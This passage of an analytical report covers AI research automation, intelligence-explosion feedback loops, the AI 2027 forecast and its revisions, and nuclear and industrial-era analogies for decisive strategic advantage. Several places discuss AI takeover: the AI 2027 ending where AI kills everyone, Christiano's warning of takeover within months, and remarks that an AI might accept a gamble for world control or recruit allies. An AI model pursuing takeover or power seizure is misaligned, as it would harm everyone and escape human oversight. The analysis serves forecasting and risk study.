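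Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter, but a change in the ratio over the decade could distort both results. The first estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. Their later paper with Cunningham calls the findings inconclusive.

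#### Whether small experiments are enough

Because the data are so poor, the dispute depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Forethought argues that more efficient software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them every year. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop them once the result is clear. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

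In Whitfill and Wu's second model, experiments that need less compute may not help, because the same efficiency gains also go into the frontier model and the gap between it and a small experiment stays as wide as before. OpenAI predicted how one known recipe would scale, but finding out which of a hundred new recipes works best at full size is harder. The finding that many past efficiency gains appeared only in large training runs is further evidence against relying on small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better methods help only up to a limit set by training compute. At that limit, capability would stop rising until the developer bought more chips.

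Their answer to that finding is that developers may have discovered methods that suit large training runs because their next runs were always going to be larger. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

The most plausible outcome is in between, with faster progress for months or a few years and then a slowdown unless the supply of chips has grown by then. AI researchers could probably make rapid progress at first with small experiments and other work that needs little compute, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. The shortage of chips would become more serious as they used up those opportunities. Experience at Anthropic can't yet settle the matter because outsiders don't know how much its experiment compute grew.

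Cunningham and colleagues suggest a direct test in which companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more their teams could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Training time and limits to efficiency

Training takes time as well as chips. If every new generation needs a two-month training run, there can be only six generations a year, however quickly AI researchers think. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion more than prevent it, because developers can use some of their efficiency gains to finish sooner. If methods become 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model in a third of the time with ten times the effective compute. But about a third of the gain, measured in doublings, then goes to speed instead of capability, which weakens the feedback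 loop.

Efficiency must also have a limit, and r falls towards zero as software approaches it. Forethought thinks the first AI able to automate research could be far below that limit. Training such a system would probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, which leaves room for improvement. Forethought also notes that if full automation arrives earlier, people will have used up fewer of the easy improvements. Shorter timelines would therefore make a software explosion somewhat more likely, as well as sooner.

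Some parts of the software have much nearer limits. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical speed, research can at most double the program's speed. A component that AI can't improve may also limit the gains from improving the rest. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them almost free. Training then costs about half as much, and the acceleration ends unless AI learns to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think AI's uneven abilities are likely to cause them.

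Early results from AI agents look more like a short burst of progress than a self-sustaining speed-up. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run and from models available by July 2026, so it may already be out of date. Still, it suggests that buying more AI labour of the same quality is a poor substitute for better AI.

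An acceleration might also stay confined to AI research and similar work. The loop needs only the abilities that help to find better methods, many of which involve optimising something a program can check. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than one that covers most economically valuable work. It could bring rapid advances in mathematics and software while messier work changed slowly. A forecaster who assumed that progress towards transformative AI always sped up as much as AI research did would then expect transformative AI too soon.

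### Chip design and chip production

All these limits are less severe if the supply of chips grows, and AI could help it grow. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider two further loops. In one, AI designs better chips, which run more and better AI. In the other, AI and robots build the factories that make the chips.

Historical estimates of r for chip design are higher than for software. In recent decades, the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about five times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If human thinking made up 60% of that effort, r for thinking alone is about 3. Davidson and colleagues double this because better chips also let developers train more capable models, then reduce it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. They lower it somewhat further because experts believe the current kind of chip is approaching its physical limits. For production,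 twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, which gives an r of 1, and any improvement in robot technology raises it.

The loops can produce a combined explosion if their r values add up to more than 1. If software and chip design each had an r of 0.7, neither could sustain an explosion alone, but their combined r of 1.4 would be enough. The table gives the odds that Davidson and colleagues assign to acceleration, assuming that people don't act to slow it.

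| Loop | On its own | Combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | – |
| Chip design | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production | about 80% | about 90% |

These combinations correspond to the kinds of explosion in Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. The odds are rough guesses from a research note shared for feedback. The loops are also not independent. For instance, all of them would be weaker if extra intelligence helped little with research.

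An r above 1 also does not indicate how soon progress becomes fast. The note's example is the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million and 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. Growth accelerated for most of two millennia but was slow for nearly all of that time. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so the hardware loops would start much more slowly than the software loop, even though they are more likely to accelerate eventually.

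The loops may still reinforce each other within a decade. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, with higher output paying for more research. Growth in the model became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this as long as AI automated further tasks fast enough. In the simulation, software research doesn't have to sustain the explosion alone, but the six-year timeline depends on automation starting immediately and past trends in AI progress continuing.

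Which loop dominates would also affect who gains power. A software explosion could happen inside one company's existing data centres, where outsiders would find it hard to observe. Such an explosion would also weaken rules based on counting chips, because the same chips would produce far more capable AI every few months. An explosion that needed new hardware would depend on firms such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. Rivals and governments would have years to see the factories going up, and some could refuse to supply the leader.

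## The AI 2027 forecast and how its dates moved

Since April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published forecasts of when AI research might speed itself up and explained its revisions. The group pushed its dates back during 2025, mainly because it rebuilt its model, then brought them forward during 2026, mainly because AI improved faster than the group had expected. In November 2026 it returned to 2027, the year of its original scenario, largely because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

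### The scenario and the model behind it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. By September 2027 AI does all of it, and progress is 50 times as fast as before. The company keeps its best models secret, China races to catch up, and a committee of company leaders and politicians decides whether to slow down. In one ending the AI kills everyone, and in the other power passes to the few people who control it.

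Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the scenario, gives the dates and research speed-ups in the underlying forecast. A superhuman coder, which matches the company's best engineer at any coding task and is faster and cheaper, arrives in March 2027 and makes research five times as fast. A superhuman AI researcher follows in July and raises the speed-up to 25 times, and a superintelligent AI researcher raises it to 250 times in November. Artificial superintelligence arrives in April 2028. The intervals are short because research is moving faster. At 5 to 25 times the ordinary pace, the four months from March to July contain 20 to 100 months of research.

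The team used two methods to estimate when the superhuman coder would arrive. One extended the trend in scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks with human results for comparison. This method then added time for things the test leaves out, such as complex codebases and work without outside feedback. The added times were very uncertain. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, gave an 80% interval of one month to four years for the time needed to make the system cheap and fast enough.

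The other method extended METR's time horizons to the length of task a superhuman coder would need to handle. It assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last, because an agent that can do one-hour tasks might chain several together. On this curve, the horizon grew from 4 hours to 2 years and 7 months during 2026, about ten doublings. A constant doubling time of three and a half months would have brought it to about 43 hours. METR's November 2026 update put recent models at about a working week, so the curve was much too steep.

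The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode of their forecasts), but their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the co-author Scott Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The mode comes before the median because these distributions have a long tail of late dates. In December 2025, for instance, Lifland gave full automation of coding a 10% chance by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with new medians, which made the team's forecasts appear to have changed more than they had.

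### The main criticism and the authors' response

Critics objected most to the assumption that doubling times would shrink. Inference Magazine's reviewer had heard that reinforcement learning was not generalising well to longer tasks, and thought a superhuman coder could arrive any time from 2027 to 2035. The team's next model kept the assumption. Thomas Kwa found in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing the parameter controlling it could move the predicted date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

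The reviewer also doubted that a superhuman coder would make research five times as fast. The scenario's company runs 200,000 copies of the coder and has 5 million chips for experiments, or 25 chips per copy. If experiments limit the pace of research, most of those copies add little. The reviewer expected research to go between 1.2 and 3 times as fast.

The team kept its assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. It argued that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some date, which can't happen under ordinary exponential growth. This is a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, but it doesn't show that the change will come within the next few years. The team let users of its model switch the assumption off, and it became less optimistic about how much AI would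 speed up research before coding was fully automated.

Kwa took another approach and left time horizons out. His model has 8 parameters, compared with the team's 33, and its central formula is

f = σ(v × ln(E / H))

where f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, E is effective compute, H is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is the logistic function. Kwa's range for v means that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. At the 13-fold yearly growth he assumes for early 2026, going from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. The full model also includes AI's help with research and slower growth in compute after 2029, and its median for 99% automation is 2032. An early date for automated research therefore doesn't require shrinking doublings, though a date as early as 2027 probably requires something like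 them.

### Later dates in 2025

The table gives each forecaster's median date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the team's term for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The first four rows come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the last applies the shift of about a year and a half that the team announced in April 2026.

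| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland's first delay followed corrections to the April model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. The larger change came with a new model in December, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model starts from METR's trend and a guess about the horizon needed for an Automated Coder, meaning AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for doublings that get easier. Once coding is automated, progress depends mostly on "research taste", the ability to choose good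 experiments and learn from them. AI that also matches the best human researcher's taste counts as a superhuman AI researcher.

The December model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the April model did. The team said better modelling changed its views more than any new evidence about AI did, so the later dates were not mainly a sign that AI had stalled.

Both forecasters then adjusted the model's output. Lifland moved the median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes. Kokotajlo had a strong intuition that it was less than five years away, but decided he was probably wrong and mostly deferred to the model.

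### Earlier dates in 2026

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with actual events and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or later if compute growth slowed.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had published its new task set, and Claude Opus 4.6 and other new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Opus 4.6, he also cut the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one.

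A rough calculation shows how much those two numbers matter. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about an hour. Reaching three working years, or about 6,000 hours, would take 12.6 more doublings, which is 69 months at the old pace. Reaching one working year would take 11 doublings, which is 44 months at the new pace. The date moves about two years earlier, and roughly three quarters of that comes from the shorter doubling time. The team's own dates are earlier than these because its model lets the doubling time shrink.

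By August the team had lost some confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They instead used the speed-up that AI gives programmers, assuming that its excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was twofold in August 2026, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder at about May 2028. If the speed-up were already fourfold, as Anthropic's staff had reported in April, the date would be about September 2027.

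The team also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on revenue, time horizons and the programmers' speed-up nearly agreed, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had supplied the inputs to all three, and the team conceded that its members might have subconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. In the latest comparison, real progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. AI's speed-up of research was well behind most of the other measures, and METR's report changed the estimate of that speed-up.

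### The return to 2027

On November 10, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. METR's figures imply nearly the same multiple, 1.72, since AI's estimated 80% share of the 0.9 increase is 0.72. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive one.

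It was also ahead of the original scenario. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, explains that the team used its model to reproduce the scenario's approximate course, in which progress reaches 1.7 times the old pace in about April 2027. If METR is right, progress reached that pace five months earlier than in the scenario.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. Their estimates for TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman researcher built that soon, and perhaps the model's weights, which would reduce any lead its developer had.

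Most of the team's simple methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September, depending on how one treats uncertainty in the inputs. Extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027. A method based on how much each capability-index point adds to research speed gives July or December. The latest date, mid-2028, comes from extending the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. Most of these methods assume no further acceleration from AI, so their dates would be too late if the acceleration continues. The date based on staff reports may instead be too early, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

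The full model gives an earlier median of February 2027. The team ran many simulated futures and kept only those with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. Such futures are rare in the model, and in the typical one AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later. February is the least trustworthy of these dates because it comes from the extreme runs of a model that had just failed. The team looked for the reason it failed but reached no firm conclusion.

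The whole revision is sensitive to METR's estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3-fold, and if AI accounted for 80% of that increase, its contribution would be only 1.24-fold.

### What other forecasters expect

METR's report prompted other forecasters to revise their dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the team's change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, warned that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he brought his estimate forward to 2030, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics.

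Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sees a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, before 2028. Digg reported his estimate in November 2026, in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait, and gave dates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published the same month. Negele and colleagues give the latest window, in a report that RAND Europe published with the Centre for Future Generations.

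| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace all human AI researchers | likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | possible within 6–12 months |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
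| Erdil | Full automation | median of 2040 |
| Negele and colleagues | AI matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work | 2030–2040, possibly earlier |

These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest. An AI that could replace Anthropic's researchers in 2027 might still be years from automating the whole economy, so the first row and Erdil's median could both be right. None of the events is transformative AI itself, which arrives only once the world has changed. The AI Futures Project assumes that development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, so a government pause would delay its milestones without proving its forecast wrong. Negele and colleagues used nothing published after November 2025, so they left out all the evidence that changed the other forecasts.

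### How accurate past forecasts have been

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitics, and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders expected progress slightly too soon, but their six-month predictions would have done well if stretched to between 6 and 18 months.

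Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but some were still far off. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

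AI 2027 is one of the most accurate forecasts in Todd's scoring, even though progress was slower than it predicted. Revenue, however, exceeded the forecast. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But the scoring covers a period when progress accelerated, which was bound to favor bold forecasts. It also mostly tests predictions about benchmarks and revenue, not whether automated research will compound. Most forecasters underestimated test scores but correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

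### How far a surprise should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that AI has already sped up progress 1.7-fold, then reads a report that it has. To reach even odds under Bayes' rule, the forecaster has to think the report is 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. If it were only five times as likely, the 4% would rise to about 17%. METR's public evidence is probably weaker than 24 to 1, since other reasonable assumptions gave total accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9.

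The 4% came from a model, however, and a sensible forecaster also allows for the model being wrong. Someone who started at 20% would need a likelihood ratio of only 4 to 1 to reach even odds. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had good reason to expect flaws in their model, so a large update was justified. On the public evidence, though, Mowshowitz's figure of somewhat under 50% for 2027 seems easier to defend than "likely".

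Mowshowitz also complained that people were making updates they should have made earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal acceleration for months, and a forecaster who expected METR to confirm it should have updated before the report came out. In the spring, Todd had argued that one above-trend model, Claude Mythos Preview, should barely change the best-guess trend, which was reasonable for one data point. By October, he thought his earlier forecasts had given too little weight to further acceleration.

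Agreement among these forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks because they rely on much of the same information. Wiblin (2026) describes how forecasts across the field shortened together in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and lengthened together later that year. In August 2025 Kokotajlo cited a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt to explain his median of late 2029, and a year later he partly deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland on the doubling time. Greenblatt had also shifted towards expecting faster progress in the spring. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he wrote that horizons on easily checked software tasks seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than the 4 times he had expected.

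Such overlap reduces the benefit of averaging forecasts. As a rough guide, if n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. With an illustrative correlation of 0.8, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. If METR has overestimated AI's share of the speed-up at Anthropic, that error makes most of the new forecasts for 2027 too early.

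## What the nuclear monopoly and the industrial powers gained from being ahead

Even if AI research is automated early, who gains power from it would depend on how far behind the rivals are and what the leader can do with its lead. The industrial powers conquered much of the world with technological leads of a few decades, but none managed to dominate the others. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years but did not gain control over the Soviet Union.

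### How a time lead becomes a capability gap

Bostrom calls a lead that would allow world domination a decisive strategic advantage, but its holder may never use it. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) notes that a leader might be too cautious or ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. The advantage also depends on the era, since weapons that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the winner may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. By that standard, the huge arsenals of the later Cold War gave neither side a decisive advantage.

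To see how a lead in time produces a gap in capability, suppose that a follower repeats the leader's path exactly, L months later. Then

gap at time t = C(t) − C(t − L)

where C is the leader's capability. The gap is everything the leader achieved during the last L months. The table works this out for a lag of six months. The last column uses Forethought's estimate that effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and assumes that a faster pace means proportionally more doublings.

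| Pace of progress | Gap in months of progress at the old pace | Gap in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 | 3.6-fold |
| Twice the old pace | 12 | 13-fold |
| Ten times the old pace | 60 | about 370,000-fold |

By Forethought's figures, the gap in the bottom row is about as wide as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. After a sudden tenfold acceleration, the leader would take six months to open that gap. It would be ahead by 33 months of progress at the old pace after three months, and by the full 60 after six.

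This assumes that the follower's lag stays fixed. If the lag shrank in proportion to the speed-up, it would be about 18 days at ten times the old pace, and the capability gap would be no wider than before. Chinese models, which trail American ones by some months, offer a present-day test of the assumption.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the industrial era

In 2019 Kokotajlo asked whether anyone could gain a decisive advantage if AI progress were gradual, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a 30-year technological lead was probably enough for domination during and after the Industrial Revolution. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, it would be three years at 10 times the pace and less than four months at 100 times. Technology companies often have leads of that length, so one could gain a decisive advantage without a sudden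 leap if its lead lasted as progress sped up.

The 30-year figure comes from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete in about a decade, and a great power of 1910 could have seized most of Africa and Asia if the other great powers had not opposed it. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by a former OpenAI researcher, adds the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

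But defeating an army doesn't guarantee control of a country. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* points out that the United States had unchallenged superiority in Vietnam and against the Taliban and still lost. North Korea resists coercion by the United States and South Korea, whose combined economies are about a thousand times as large as its own. A 30-year lead looks sufficient for winning a conventional battle but quite unreliable for dominating a country.

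For a six-month lead to equal 20 to 30 years of progress at the old pace, progress would also have to be 40 to 60 times as fast as before, which is far beyond anything observed. METR measured about twice the old pace at Anthropic. The *AI 2027* scenario reaches 50 times, but that multiple applies to AI research. Military technology could advance much more slowly than the AI that designs it, because armies would still have to build the new weapons, test them and train people to use them.

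#### Leaks, trade and coalitions

If a 30-year lead was enough, we still need to explain why no industrial power got that far ahead of the others. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the drawings and the expertise. Kokotajlo answered that these people had an entire economy to steal from and decades to do it. An AI company would have to keep its ideas inside one organisation for only a few years or months, and people would not leak secrets ten times as often just because research had become ten times as fast.

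That is plausible for steady leaks, such as those from employees changing jobs. It is less convincing for theft of a model's weights, which would transfer years of work at once. AI 2027 itself expects that China could probably steal the recipe for an automated researcher.

A company that refuses to sell its best models gives up revenue that it needs for chips, and rivals who trade with one another may outgrow it. Christiano was willing to accept that a major power could pull ahead technologically and easily win a war, but not that something as small as a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology, not going to war with it.

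Small groups have taken over large states before. In *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, one participant cites Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an American empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others respond that local rebels joined the Spanish in large numbers and that European diseases did much of the damage. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could also recruit allies. The case shows that a small force with better technology can win when its opponents are divided, so politics matters at least as much as the size of the lead.

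Rivals could also unite against a leader by pooling their research and withholding it from the leader. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work, because a large coalition has more people who might leak to the leader than the leader has who might leak to the coalition. The industrial powers didn't need to pool their research, because several of them were always near the frontier and each could block the others.

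#### The flaw Kokotajlo found

In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the central step of his argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. This is the fixed lag in the table above, and it holds only if each car supplies its own acceleration. Research that everyone can read is more like a strong wind behind both cars. It speeds them up equally, so the distance between them hardly grows, and the second car covers that distance in less and less time.

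Suppose a leading company has 500 unpublished ideas and its closest rival gains 1,000 ideas a year from all sources, so the rival is half a year behind. If public discoveries then make the rival's progress ten times as fast, the same 500 ideas give the company a lead of only 18 days. To stay half a year ahead, it would need 5,000 unpublished ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produced only a small share of the progress, keeping a three-year lead through such an acceleration would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

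A lag therefore stays fixed only to the extent that the leader's acceleration is private. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably have enough. Conditions in 2026 favour the leader more than his example of public research suggests, since AI companies publish little about their best methods, and Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to avoid helping competitors. But several companies have strong models to speed up their own research, which would keep the lags between them roughly fixed, and they can still learn from one another, which would shorten those lags.

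### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. For a little over four years, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons.

In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight, according to Grace (2015) in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 five million times. The research group AI Impacts equates the jump between 1940 and 1945 with about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate (*Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*).

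The first nuclear weapons may not have been a jump in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, while TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb, the figure for the first nine bombs was $111,000 a ton. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the bomb casing. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a LessWrong post, finds that the first bombs cost about as much per person killed as firebombing, and that those of 1950 cost about a tenth as much. In 1945, the bomb gave the United States a very compact way to do what it could already do to Japanese cities with fleets of ordinary bombers.

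The United States also had very few bombs. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table of historical statistics, lists 6 in 1945, 11 in 1946, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. Other counts are lower. According to one that AI Impacts cites, the country had built nine bombs by the end of the 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll and had already exploded five of them. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for seven bombs, with none fully assembled. In September 1945 the air force had requested at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, and included a map of the Soviet Union with the request. By Gartner's count, the stockpile passed 123 only in 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

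Hardly anyone knew how weak the arsenal was. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, asked publicly in 1949 whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes him as saying that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. Secrecy kept the Soviet Union from learning of this weakness, but it also kept most American politicians from judging what the monopoly was worth.

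#### Why the lead did not become domination

Some writers think the United States could have dominated other countries while it alone had nuclear weapons, but chose not to. Scott Alexander argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that a country with nuclear weapons and the will to use them automatically wins every conflict with a country that has none. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive war for this reason, in 1947 according to Alexander. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* supposes that the United States probably had a decisive advantage and could have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb, but asks to hear from someone who knows the history better.

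The stockpile figures are strong evidence against a decisive American advantage in 1947. The United States had at most a few dozen bombs, each about as powerful as the ones dropped on Japan, and its bomber command was still working out how to use them. It could have destroyed several cities. In the discussion of Bostrom's chapter, a participant recalls that the Soviet Union recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The Soviet army could have answered an atomic attack by overrunning the rest of Europe. The case for a decisive advantage is much better for 1949, when the United States had 235 bombs, but the monopoly was ending by then.

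Restraint also mattered. Another participant, applying Bostrom's point about risk, says a government facing even odds of controlling the world or being destroyed would probably decline the gamble, while an AI without such caution might accept it. In 1946 the United States instead proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines. Despite its monopoly, the United States didn't get the Soviet Union to forgo the bomb, and the talks failed partly because American leaders had limited interest and partly because Stalin distrusted them.

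#### How the monopoly ended

The Soviet Union had several well-placed agents inside the Manhattan Project who supplied significant details of the American design, as the historian Michael Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, adds that the Soviet programme also benefited from American goods supplied openly under wartime Lend-Lease.

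Espionage was only part of the explanation. Gordin argues that the physics was comparatively easy and that Soviet scientists had begun work on it during the war. Shortages of uranium and heavy industry held them back. The United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium and kept this secret, and the Soviet Union had to search Central Asia for its own. Stalin overcame these shortages by seizing industrial plant from occupied Europe and sacrificing the needs of Soviet civilians. The stolen designs saved time because the government was prepared to provide the materials and industry needed to use them. For AI, the equivalent of uranium and factories is the supply of advanced chips, which a thief cannot copy.

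American forecasters overestimated how far behind the Soviet Union was. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave estimates of up to 20 years. In September 1948 the CIA put the probable date of a Soviet test in mid-1953, almost four years too late. Gordin notes that this should have been an easy forecast, since it concerned one rival and one technology that the Americans already understood. A company or government that plans around a rival's lag in AI has a harder forecast to make.

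The American lead in number of bombs was wider in 1949, when the monopoly ended, than in any earlier year, but it began to matter less. A country that can destroy several of its enemy's cities can deter an attack even if the enemy has ten times as many bombs. Soviet leaders understood how exposed they were until they had that ability. In 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, hinted that they already had the secret of the bomb, and after their first test they said nothing, to gain time to build a stockpile. A follower in AI might likewise need only enough capability to deter an attack, in which case the gap in the table above would overstate the leader's power.

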